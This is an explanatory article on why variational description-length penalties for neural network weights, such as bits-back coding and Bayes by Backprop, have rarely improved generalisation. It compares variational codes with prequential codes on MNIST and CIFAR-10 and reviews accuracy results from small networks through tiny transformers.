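# Why variational description-length penalties have rarely improved generalisation in deep networks

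## What is a variational description length, and why was it expected to help networks generalise?

The variational description length of a trained neural network is the length, in bits, of a message that would convey the training labels to someone who lacks them, including whatever the message must convey about the network's weights. Researchers use it as a training objective by fitting a probability distribution over the weights, rather than a single value for each, and adjusting that distribution to make the message as short as possible. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp (1993) proposed the method as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit the accidents of its training examples and then do badly on new ones. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues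 (2025) wrote that work on compressible networks, including this method, had not yet produced a penalty that reliably improves generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set.

Hinton and van Camp argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of the training cases. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimises the combined length of two descriptions, one of the model and one of how the data depart from it. A more complex model lengthens the first description and shortens the second, so extra complexity is justified only when it shortens the second by more than it lengthens the first.

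### Sending labels to someone who has the inputs

Suppose a sender has the training inputs, say 50,000 photographs, and their labels, while a receiver has only the photographs. Before the sender looks at the labels, the two may agree on anything, such as a network's architecture and training procedure, without adding to the code length. The code length is the number of bits the sender then needs to transmit all the labels without error.

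By Claude Shannon's coding theorem, if a sender and receiver share a model that gives the correct label probability P, the sender can convey that label in −log₂ P bits. A label takes 0.15 bits if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. As Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, the sum over the training set is exactly the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training minimises. Ordinary training therefore already shortens a message, but only if we pretend that the receiver has the trained network.

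The simplest code for the labels uses no model and takes log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that is 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. For the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, it is about 199,000 bits. A network helps compress the labels only if the code that uses it is shorter than this.

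The obvious way to encode labels with a network is a two-part code, in which the sender first transmits one definite setting of the weights, then the labels given those weights. The first part is short when there are few candidate models. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* works through a case with nine candidates, where identifying the best one takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, which is negligible once there is a fair amount of data. But for a network with a million weights, commonly stored at 32 bits each, the first part takes 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier put this at about 200 times the length of the raw-label code for CIFAR-10. At 32 bits per weight, a message as long as that raw-label code could specify only about 5,200 weights, with no bits left for the labels.

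A better code for the weights helps less than one might hope. Sender and receiver can agree on a prior, a probability distribution over weight values, and on a tolerance t to which the sender rounds each weight. A weight w then takes −log₂ t − log₂ p(w) bits, where p is the density of the prior. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and weights rounded to the nearest thousandth, a typical weight takes about 12 bits, and a million weights still take over 70 times as many bits as the raw-label code. The tolerance is also awkward to choose because, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, it changes the balance between the two parts of the code.

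Hinton and van Camp observed that, under a Gaussian prior, minimising the two-part code with a fixed tolerance is the same as weight decay, the common practice of adding the sum of squared weights to the loss. This is because −log p(w) is then a constant plus a multiple of w². They took the success of weight decay as support for the description-length idea in a crude form. But this form encodes every weight at the same fine precision, which they called "a terrible waste of bits". Many weights could change considerably without much effect on the predictions, so a sensible code would describe those weights less precisely.

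### How the sender gets the bits back

Their remedy was to make the weights noisy. Training produces a distribution q over the weights, called the approximate posterior, which in their version is a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight. Although each weight now has two numbers instead of one, the bits-back argument shows that the sender need not send either. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the coding scheme to Wallace in 1990 and the name to Hinton and van Camp.

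The sender trains the network to obtain q. The sender must choose specific weights to send, so it draws them at random from q. This draw uses random bits. Suppose the sender takes those bits from a second message that the receiver also needs, and that is already compressed so well that it looks random. The second message then determines which weights the sender draws.

The sender now transmits the drawn weights with the code based on the prior, using −log₂ t − log₂ p(w) bits for each weight, and then the labels, whose code length depends on those weights. So far this takes as many bits as the two-part code. After decoding, the receiver has the inputs, weights and labels, so it can run the agreed training procedure on the inputs and labels and reconstruct q exactly. From q and the weights, it can then recover the random bits that the sender used to draw them, and so read the second message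 without any further transmission. The sender can therefore subtract that message's length, −log₂ t − log₂ q(w) bits for each weight, from the total.

The tolerance t appears in both the number of bits sent and the number recovered, so it cancels and can be arbitrarily small. The difference is log₂ [q(w)/p(w)], and its average over draws from q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

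Suppose the prior for one weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training gives the weight mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Rounded to a thousandth, the drawn weight takes 12.0 bits to send on average, and the receiver gets 8.7 bits back. Rounded to a millionth, it takes 22.0 bits, and the receiver gets 18.7 back. The net description length is 3.3 bits in both cases.

The argument holds only if the training procedure is exactly reproducible, since otherwise the receiver will reconstruct the wrong q. As Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) point out in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, the refund also depends on sending the labels along with the weights, so someone who wants to store a network and discard the training data cannot rebuild q. For that case they propose a scheme in which sender and receiver use a shared random number generator to produce the same long list of weight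 settings drawn from the prior. The sender picks an entry that is approximately a draw from q and transmits only its position in the list, which takes about as many bits as the divergence. However, the list must grow exponentially with the divergence. Flamich (2025), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, shows that this difficulty is general, and that general-purpose schemes of this kind are infeasible in practice unless the problem has extra structure to exploit. These limits don't affect training, which requires only the length of the message.

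### The variational code and the evidence lower bound

Adding the price of the weights to the price of the labels gives the length of the variational code:

L(q) = KL(q ‖ p) + E_q[ −log P(labels | inputs, w) ]

The first part, the KL term, is the code length for the weights. The second part, the data term, is the expected code length for the labels when the network predicts them with weights drawn from q. L is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2, or in nats if they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

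The same quantity turns up in Bayesian statistics by a route that has nothing to do with messages. A Bayesian starts from the prior, observes the labels and computes the exact posterior, the distribution over weights that Bayes' rule prescribes. For neural networks nobody can compute it, so variational inference looks for the closest distribution within some manageable family. Bayes' rule says that p(w) × P(labels | inputs, w) equals P(labels | inputs) times the exact posterior density at w. Substituting this into L gives

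L(q) = −log P(labels | inputs) + KL(q ‖ exact posterior)

P(labels | inputs) is the marginal likelihood, or evidence: the probability of the labels averaged over weights drawn from the prior. It does not depend on q, so shortening the code brings q closer to the exact posterior. Because the divergence between the two is never negative, −L is at most the log of the evidence. This is why −L is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and minimising the variational code length L is the same as maximising the ELBO.

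The second formula also shows two reasons a code can be long. The marginal likelihood may be low, which means the architecture and prior suit the data badly, and no choice of q can fix that. Or q may match the exact posterior poorly, which adds the divergence between the two to the code length.

The usual choice for q is the family Hinton and van Camp used, independent Gaussians, which is now called a mean-field posterior. For a million weights, it needs two million numbers, whereas a Gaussian that included every correlation would need about 500 billion for its covariances alone. Hinton and van Camp admitted that it was unclear how much ignoring the correlations would hurt, but they expected training to compensate in part. A mean-field code uses more bits than necessary for weights whose noise is correlated, so training should push towards solutions where the noise is independent.

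### What one weight costs

For a weight with prior N(0, 1) and approximate posterior N(m, s²), the KL term is

(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²) / 2 nats

and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

| Mean m | Standard deviation s | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

A weight whose distribution stays at the prior adds no bits to the description length. Once a weight is fairly precise, each further decimal digit of precision adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, whatever its mean. Moving the mean away from zero adds bits in proportion to the square of the distance, so moving it from 0 to 1 adds 0.7 bits and moving it from 0 to 3 adds 6.5.

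These code lengths are far below 32 bits, but they still add up to too much in a large network. If the bits needed to encode CIFAR-10's raw labels were divided equally among a million weights, each weight would get 0.17 bits. A weight with mean zero could then narrow its standard deviation from 1 to only about 0.68, and no bits would be left to encode the labels. A useful code for a network of that size has to leave most weights at or near the prior and concentrate its bits on the few that matter.

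### How training works

The KL term has the closed form above, so its gradient is easy to compute. The data term is harder because it averages the loss over the weight distribution q. Hinton and van Camp could compute it exactly only for networks with a single hidden layer, linear outputs and squared error, and even then they needed precomputed tables to pass means and variances through the hidden units. Few researchers used the method over the next eighteen years.

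*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) replaced the exact calculation with sampling. At each step the program draws weights from q, runs the network and computes the usual gradient by backpropagation. The average of that gradient over draws is the gradient of the data term with respect to the means. The exact gradient with respect to the variances involves second derivatives of the loss. Graves approximated this gradient with half the squared gradient from backpropagation, which becomes more accurate as the network fits the data better. The method made a description-length objective usable with any network that has a differentiable log loss.

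His update for the variances also shows what the objective does to each weight. Setting it to zero gives

1/s² = 1/σ² + (sum over training examples of the squared gradient)

where σ² is the variance of the prior. If the loss hardly responds to a weight, the sum is small and the weight stays as vague as the prior. If many examples depend on the weight, the sum is large and training narrows it.

In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues removed the approximation with a method they named Bayes by Backprop. They write each weight as w = m + s·ε, where ε is noise from a standard Gaussian, and set s = ln(1 + e^ρ) to keep it positive. For a fixed ε, w is a differentiable function of m and ρ, so backpropagation gives unbiased gradients for both. The gradient for s is the gradient for w multiplied by ε, plus the contribution of the KL term. If noise in either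 direction raises the loss, the product is positive and the update shrinks s. Learning both m and ρ for each weight doubles the number of trainable parameters.

Because Blundell and colleagues could estimate the KL term from the same samples, they did not need a prior that allowed them to calculate it exactly. They used a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow, which makes most weights likely to lie close to zero but still allows a few large ones. They fixed the shape of this prior in advance, whereas Graves had refitted the mean and variance of a Gaussian prior after every update.

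When training uses small batches of data, the KL term must be divided among them, because the sender transmits the weights only once for the whole training set. An equal split gives each of B batches 1/B of the term. Blundell and colleagues preferred to put most of it on the first few batches of each pass, so that the data dominate the later ones, with the shares still adding up to one.

### Why a short code should mean good predictions

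Any q that minimises L is a compromise. It must be, in the words of the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), "narrow" enough that the weights it covers all fit the training data, and "wide" enough to stay close to the prior. The description is shortest when q covers a region of weight space where the network predicts well even with noise added to the weights. A solution that works only at one exact setting takes longer to describe because its weights must be specified to more digits. The objective should therefore favour networks that tolerate noise, and a network with imprecise weights has little room to store particulars of the training set.

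Memorising an arbitrary label also doesn't shorten the message on average. Suppose one CIFAR-10 label follows no pattern, perhaps because somebody mislabelled the photograph. Storing it in the weights saves at most the 3.3 bits or so needed to send it under the raw-label code, but storing an arbitrary label takes at least that many bits on average. A rule that helps with thousands of photographs can shorten the message, because the sender describes the rule once and saves bits on every label it helps predict.

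Because there are few short messages, any code the two parties agree on beforehand has at most a 1 in 2^k chance of shortening a set of purely random labels by k bits or more. Even a 100-bit saving is extremely unlikely to happen by luck. Blier and Ollivier saw this effect when they trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST digits, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Ordinary training can fit the random labels, but under variational training their code length settled at that of the raw-label code and the KL term fell to zero, so the weights had stored no information about them. With the true labels, the code was shorter than the raw-label code, and about half its length was information in the weights.

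So training with this objective can avoid memorising noise, at least in a network of this size. Expecting the network to generalise requires a further assumption, that regularities which compress the training labels will also hold for new inputs. Yang and colleagues say it is debated whether such reasoning holds for networks with far more weights than examples. Graves was confident of it in 2011. On a slide for the conference presentation, he reasoned that the more the weights store about the training data, the more bits it takes to send them, and concluded "no overfitting". If that were right, nobody would need to hold back part of the training data to decide when to stop training. In his speech-recognition experiments, he found that he could do without held-out data as long as the network was compressing its targets substantially. But the code length leaves out the description of the architecture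 and the prior, and he cautioned that the guarantee is lost if either carries much information about the labels.

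## How short are the codes that variational training finds?

Variational training compresses the labels of standard image datasets, but other methods find much shorter codes for the same labels. Blier and Ollivier showed this in 2018 by measuring how far deep networks can compress the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the message must also convey the network. The result surprised them because variational training minimises the code length directly, whereas the code that beat it relies on ordinary training, which does not.

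### The variational measurement

Blier and Ollivier gave every weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, which they picked because it gave the shortest codes. They used a mean-field Gaussian as the approximate posterior. Strictly, the sender should also transmit the standard deviation, as in the adaptive variational codes that Shaw and colleagues define, but this adds only a few dozen bits.

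They tried fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, and a small convolutional network modelled on the 1990s LeNet design, with about 62,000 weights on CIFAR-10. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and drew one set of weights at each step. In the main text they report that the small convolutional networks compressed best, but in the appendix they report that the fully connected ones did.

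They kept the network with the shortest code, whatever its accuracy, and tested it with a single draw of weights from q. Both choices tend to lower test accuracy. Someone who wanted good predictions would select the network on held-out data and either predict with the mean weights or average the predictions from many draws.

### A code that never sends the weights

The competitor was the prequential code, which sends the labels in blocks and trains a new network after each block. Suppose the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, and so on up to t_S, the last example in the training set. Write ŵₛ for the weights that the agreed training procedure produces from the first tₛ examples. The code length is

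L_preq = t₁ log₂ K + Σₛ −log₂ P(labels tₛ+1 to tₛ₊₁ | their inputs, ŵₛ)

where s runs from 1 to S − 1.

For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier ended the blocks at 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling up to 40,960. The sender transmits the first 10 labels with the raw-label code, which takes 33 bits. Both parties then train a network on these 10 labelled images, using the same random seed and stopping rule so that their weights are identical. The sender uses that network's predictions to encode labels 11 to 20. Both parties then train on all 20 examples, and the sender uses the new network to encode labels 21 to 40. The sender encodes the final 9,040 labels with the thirteenth and last network, which is trained on 40,960 examples.

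Early on, this can take more bits than the raw-label code. If a poorly trained network gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, that label takes twice as many bits as it would under the raw-label code. But the early blocks are small, and networks trained on at least 20,480 examples encode 59% of the labels.

The prequential length is a running total of test losses as the training set grows. The network that encodes a label has not trained on it, so memorising labels shortens the code only if it helps with later ones. Short prequential codes and good test accuracy therefore tend to go together by construction, and their agreement is weak evidence that compression causes generalisation.

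For this code, Blier and Ollivier trained larger networks in the ordinary way, with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Their best MNIST network had eight convolutional layers, and their best CIFAR-10 network had thirteen. They also trained the CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the photographs.

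| Code | MNIST (kbits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

These figures come from their main table. In the text and an appendix table, they instead report 24.1 kbits and 95.5% accuracy for the variational code on MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They don't explain the difference, which is too small to change the comparison. The variational code takes 0.37 bits per label on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.07 and 0.91 for the prequential code.

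The variational code is short compared with other codes that send weights. Blier and Ollivier calculated lower bounds for several of these from published results, counting only the bits for the weights. Pruned and quantised networks needed over 400 kbits on MNIST and over 14,000 kbits on CIFAR-10. Another method confines training to a random low-dimensional subspace, so the sender transmits only the coordinates within it. On CIFAR-10 that took 2,900 coordinates at 32 bits each, or 92.8 kbits for the weights alone, which is more than the whole variational code. Havasi and colleagues implemented their own scheme for sending draws from q, and it also gave smaller networks than pruning and quantisation did at the same test accuracy.

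In Blier and Ollivier's random-label experiment, where there was nothing to learn, variational training matched the raw-label code, which is essentially the best any code can do. It fell short when the labels had a great deal of structure.

### Where the extra bits could come from

For a given network and prior, the excess of the variational code over the prequential code splits exactly into two terms:

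L_var − L_preq = KL(q ‖ exact posterior) + (L_Bayes − L_preq)

Here L_Bayes is the exact Bayesian code length, −log₂ P(labels | inputs). The divergence is never negative, but the difference in brackets can have either sign.

Blier and Ollivier print the divergence as running from the exact posterior to q. This is a slip, since the ELBO identity gives the direction shown here, and the direction affects where to look for the missing bits. Suppose the exact posterior consists of 1,000 separate, equally probable regions, and q matches one of them perfectly but ignores the rest. The divergence from q to the posterior is only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, but the reverse divergence could be enormous.

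A similar calculation applies to the copies of a solution produced by relabelling its hidden units. A layer of 256 units has 256! orderings, so settling on one of them lengthens the code by at most about 1.7 kbits. Two such layers would account for at most about 3.4 kbits of an 18-kbit gap on MNIST or a 44-kbit gap on CIFAR-10, so missing these copies cannot be the main problem.

Blier and Ollivier suggested several possible causes but did not settle on one. Training may have failed to find the best q in the mean-field family, or even the best mean-field q may be far from the exact posterior. Either would increase the divergence. The exact Bayesian code may also itself be longer than the prequential one, in which case no improvement to q could close the gap.

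Exact Bayesian inference can give a longer code than ordinary training. The marginal likelihood is a product of predictions, one for each label given all the earlier ones. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) treats this Bayesian mixture code as one kind of prequential code. At each step, it averages predictions over the exact posterior given the labels sent so far. L_Bayes − L_preq is therefore the difference in accumulated test loss between an ideal Bayesian learner and a network trained in the ordinary way. The Bayesian learner will have the higher loss if its prior spreads its probability over too many networks that predict badly, because it takes many labels to rule them out.

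Classical theory gives little reason to expect such a gap. Under strong assumptions, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length, which is the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels plus (d/2) log₂ n bits for a model with d parameters and n examples. For the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the parameter term alone would be about 484 kbits, nearly three times the length of the raw-label code. The variational code is far shorter, so the formula is not a useful guide to code lengths for networks like these. As Blier and Ollivier point out, deep networks usually satisfy none of its assumptions.

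They did not expect the prior to be a key factor. They had tried Gaussian priors with various variances, and a conjugate prior that lets the Gaussian's parameters vary, with similar results. They also noted that Gaussian initialisation and weight decay, which acts like a Gaussian prior, are common in successful deep learning. This is a reason to doubt that the Gaussian's width was the problem, but it leaves other shapes of prior untested. Width may still matter in other settings. He and Lin got short codes for MNIST images only with a standard deviation near 0.1, and *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) also describes variational training as sensitive to the prior's variance.

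### Was the comparison fair?

The two codes in the table come from different networks. On CIFAR-10, the best prequential network was larger and used augmentation and batch normalisation, neither of which Blier and Ollivier list for the variational networks. The 44-kbit gap therefore includes differences in architecture and training as well as the two terms above. When Blier and Ollivier ran the same thirteen-layer network without augmentation or batch normalisation, the prequential code was longer, so part of the advantage comes from those two techniques.

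The difference in size seems a weaker objection. Neither code length includes a description of the architecture, so variational training could have used a large network. Blier and Ollivier observed that choosing by variational code length favours smaller networks than choosing by held-out accuracy, so the small size is partly a result of the method. However, they describe only small variational designs in detail, so it is hard to know how thoroughly they tested large ones.

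The MNIST comparison is cleaner because the paper mentions dropout but no augmentation or batch normalisation. The prequential code is still more than five times shorter than the variational code.

The prequential code also has a drawback, because large networks predict badly after only a few examples and the extra bits used for those early labels stay in the total. This is called the catch-up phenomenon. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the raw-label code after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length only fell below the raw-label code's after 5,000.

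Blier and Ollivier reduced this waste by switching models between blocks. For each block, the sender picks the best of four options: the raw-label code, a small convolutional network, or the large network with either training recipe. Telling the receiver the choices takes at most 26 bits, and the CIFAR-10 code falls from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. The MNIST code barely changes, from 4.10 to 4.05 kbits. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) cautions that the result applies to one switching pattern, not to a class of models. The 45.3 kbit figure is better for comparing single networks, but 34.6 kbits is a legitimate measure of how far the labels can be compressed, and the variational code looks worse against it.

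### A case where the two codes agree

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) computed both codes on a different kind of problem and found no such gap. They worked with probes, classifiers that predict a linguistic property from the internal activations of a language model whose weights stay fixed. Their first task was to predict the part of speech of 950,028 words from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, so that the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

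| ELMo layer | Real tags, variational (kbits) | Real tags, prequential (kbits) | Random tags, variational (kbits) | Random tags, prequential (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163 | 173 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | 85 | 96 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | 103 | 115 | 612 | 717 |

The variational code is 6% to 15% shorter than the prequential code in every case. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison for ten probe designs, and the variational code was shorter in all 60 cases, by 2% to 29%. Some of the difference arises because their prequential code sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. This takes about 5 kbits, a sizeable share of the 10 to 12 kbits that separate the codes on real tags.

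On a second set of seven tasks, including naming entities and labelling grammatical relations, neither code was consistently shorter. With the trained ELMo, the prequential code was shorter in 13 of 21 comparisons, but never by more than about 14%. The variational code did best on the smallest dataset (6,851 labels), where it took 11.5 kbits for layer 0 and the prequential code took 15.9. The variational code was also shorter in every comparison that used a randomly initialised ELMo.

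Voita and Titov called the agreement surprising given the earlier result, and speculated that the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used might have caused that result. Voita and Titov's method used a prior that favours sparse networks and removes whole units during training, and they trained for 200 passes through the data. The number of weights is unlikely to explain the difference. The main probe began with about 2.1 million weights, more than twice the number of labels and far more than the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had. For layer 0 with real tags, training pruned the probe to about 17,000 weights.

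But the probes also had an easier task. An image classifier must learn useful features from pixels, and its code must describe them. A probe gets its features from ELMo as inputs, which the receiver already has. The experiment shows that a variational code can match a prequential one when a fairly simple rule connects the inputs to the labels. We can't separate the effect of the sparse prior from that of the ready-made features, because both changed at once.

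### Later measurements

Prequential codes have become shorter since 2018. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, replaced the series of separate networks with one that trains continuously. The network is tested on each new batch of examples before training on it, and it keeps revisiting earlier examples. They also adjusted the network's confidence during training so that its probabilities better matched its errors.

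Their best code for MNIST was 2,100 nats, or about 3.0 kbits, and their best for CIFAR-10 was 22,100 nats, or 31.9 kbits. Much of the improvement came from details of training. With one convolutional design on CIFAR-10, adding the confidence adjustment, softened training labels and standardised weights cut the code from 46.7 to 33.6 kbits. A prequential length depends heavily on the training recipe, and the 2018 figure of 45.3 kbits was well above what was possible.

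Bornschein and colleagues found that larger networks could compress better from the start. Narrowing a network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, made its predictions worse at every stage of the sequence. On the much larger ImageNet, a 101-layer network beat shallower ones from the beginning. Blier and Ollivier saw the opposite with variational codes, where small networks did better.

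Researchers still use the prequential code to measure what a network has learned, for instance in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). Subtracting the final network's training loss from the prequential length gives an estimate of the information in its weights, a quantity that Yang and colleagues relate to test error. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) suggests that even this estimate is usually too high. It compares the estimate with one from requential coding, an explicit code in which a student network learns from synthetic data that a teacher network generates. The requential estimate is typically smaller. Variational codes are also still in use. For example, *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) uses them to judge which of two variables causes the other.

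Variational codes have improved too. Ober and Aitchison (2020), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, measured the ELBO on CIFAR-10 with no data augmentation and the KL term at full weight, so their figures convert directly into code lengths. They kept the network and prior fixed and changed only the approximate posterior. A mean-field posterior gave a code of 1.06 nats per label, or 76.5 kbits in total. Making each layer's weights depend on those already drawn for the layers below shortened the code to 0.68 nats per label, or 49.1 kbits. This second posterior passes 500 learned pseudo-images through the lower layers and fits the next layer's weights to them by Bayesian linear regression.

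| CIFAR-10 code | Source | Length (kbits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, mean-field | Blier and Ollivier | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Variational, mean-field | Ober and Aitchison | 76.5 | 80.3% |
| Variational, layers correlated | Ober and Aitchison | 49.1 | 86.7% |
| Prequential | Blier and Ollivier | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | Blier and Ollivier | 34.6 | 93.3% |
| Prequential, continuous training | Bornschein and colleagues | 31.9 | 94.2% |

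The network and prior did not change, so the exact Bayesian code length did not either. The 27 kbits between Ober and Aitchison's two codes must therefore come from the divergence between q and the exact posterior. For that network, the mean-field code was at least 27 kbits longer than the exact Bayesian one. Some of this excess may come from failing to find the best mean-field q, but a large part of the problem is in the approximate posterior. Replacing their prior with a simpler Gaussian, whose scale was also learned, changed the code lengths by only 4 to 5 kbits.

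They also found a possible reason why variational selection favours small networks. On artificial data generated by a linear rule, the ELBO of posteriors that treat layers as independent worsened rapidly as the networks got deeper and wider. The ELBO of the posterior with correlated layers worsened much more slowly with depth and improved with width.

A shorter code did not always mean better predictions, though. A third posterior, which allowed correlations within layers but not between them, shortened the CIFAR-10 code from 76.5 to 60.6 kbits, but its accuracy was 79.0%, slightly below the mean-field version's 80.3%.

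Bornschein and colleagues measured no variational codes, and Ober and Aitchison measured no prequential ones, so neither of these later studies repeats the original comparison in full. The best variational code in the table is still 17 kbits longer than the best prequential code. Some of that gap may come from further error in the approximate posterior, and some from the larger network and the augmentation used for the prequential code. The exact Bayesian code for the smaller network could also be longer than 31.9 kbits, but nobody can compute it.

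## Has variational training improved accuracy on unseen data?

Variational training improved accuracy in early experiments on small networks, but by 2015 it performed only about as well as dropout, a much simpler method. In 2021 experiments on transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, it did far worse than ordinary training.

### Early results

Hinton and van Camp chose a task where overfitting was almost certain. Their network predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements, and it had 521 weights but only 105 training examples. They tested it on another 420 molecules and divided its squared error by the error from always guessing the mean, so a network that does no better than that guess scores about 1.

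| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.967 |
| Weight decay, tuned on training data | 0.317 |
| Weight decay, tuned on test data | 0.291 |
| Linear regression with weight decay, tuned on test data | 0.291 |
| Variational training | 0.286 |

In Hinton and van Camp's experiment, variational training had about 10% less error than fairly tuned weight decay. They called the results preliminary, and there are two other reasons for caution. A penalised linear model did almost as well, so the task hardly needed a hidden layer. They also used a prior made of five Gaussians, which they fitted during training, whereas weight decay corresponds to a single fixed Gaussian, so the gain could have come from the prior and not from the noise in the weights.

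The network that scored 0.286 also did not have the shortest code. When they applied the full KL term from the start, the weights quickly became equal and the network used its output bias to predict the mean every time. This network had a relative error of about 1, yet its total description was the shortest they found. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the description-length principle or for their way of describing weights. To avoid this solution, they started the KL coefficient at 0.05 and raised it to 1 in stages, which led to a network with a longer code and much better predictions.

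Graves worked on a larger problem, recognising phonemes (the basic sounds of speech) in the TIMIT collection of recorded sentences. He trained the same 139,536-weight recurrent network in several ways and tested each version on 192 utterances.

| Method | Phoneme error |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 27.4% |
| Ordinary training | 27.1% |
| Penalty on absolute weights, best version | 25.4% |
| Fixed weight noise, no effective KL term | 25.4% |
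| Fixed weight noise, fitted Gaussian prior | 24.7% |
| Learned weight noise, fitted Gaussian prior | 23.8% |

Variational training with learned noise beat every baseline. But Graves got about half of its 3.3-point gain over ordinary training just by adding noise of a fixed size to the weights, with a uniform prior that makes the KL term constant. The two networks with a Gaussian prior were also trained on all 3,696 utterances, while the others had 184 of them held out for validation, which makes the effect of the penalty itself harder to measure.

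In Graves's TIMIT experiments, at least, learning the noise level both shortened the code, from 54% to 29% of the length of a uniform code, and reduced the error. Graves got the error down to 23.3% by removing weights and retraining. That would have been the best result on TIMIT if another group had not reached 20.5% shortly before with deep belief networks, an older kind of layered model.

On MNIST, Blundell and colleagues compared Bayes by Backprop with dropout and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using networks with two hidden layers.

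| Test error on MNIST | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| SGD with dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Variational, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Variational, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With a Gaussian prior, variational training was no better than unregularised SGD, and it got worse as the network grew. It became competitive only with a prior that mixed a wide and a narrow Gaussian. Even then, the largest network misclassified only four fewer of the 10,000 test digits than it did with dropout, a difference well within chance. The smallest network misclassified 15 fewer.

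Blundell and colleagues also tuned variational training more than the other methods. They tried three learning rates for every method, but for variational training they also varied the number of weight samples and three settings of the prior. A full grid of the values they list has 324 combinations. Each variational update took about twice as long as one with dropout, so there was little reason to switch for accuracy alone.

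### Failure on transformers

Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, tested variational training on two synthetic prediction tasks, part-of-speech tagging of English words, and MNIST. Their transformers were tiny, with one or two attention blocks and hidden layers of at most 64 units. They compared ordinary training with an ensemble of 30 networks and several approximate Bayesian methods, including the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a network's weights after ordinary training, and concrete dropout, which learns its own dropout rates.

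| Method | Part-of-speech accuracy | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Ensemble of 30 | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Concrete dropout | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| Laplace approximation | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| Gaussian variational, all weights | 87.1% | 10.1% |
| Gaussian variational, first attention layer only | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Gaussian noise on attention | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| Dirichlet attention | 96.8% | 97.4% |

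The MNIST figure of 10.1% is chance level, since there are ten digits. That network failed to train, so the 88-point gap doesn't measure how much a working description-length penalty reduces accuracy. The network's average log-likelihood, the log of the probability it assigned to the correct digit, was −3.18 nats. This is equivalent to 4.6 bits per label, compared with 3.3 under the raw-label code. Variational training can work on MNIST with other architectures, as Blundell and colleagues and Blier and Ollivier have shown.

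The variationally trained network learned part-of-speech tagging but made over four times as many errors as the ordinary one. Squared error rose only from 1.00 to 1.08 on one synthetic task, but from 1.17 to 2.95 on the other.

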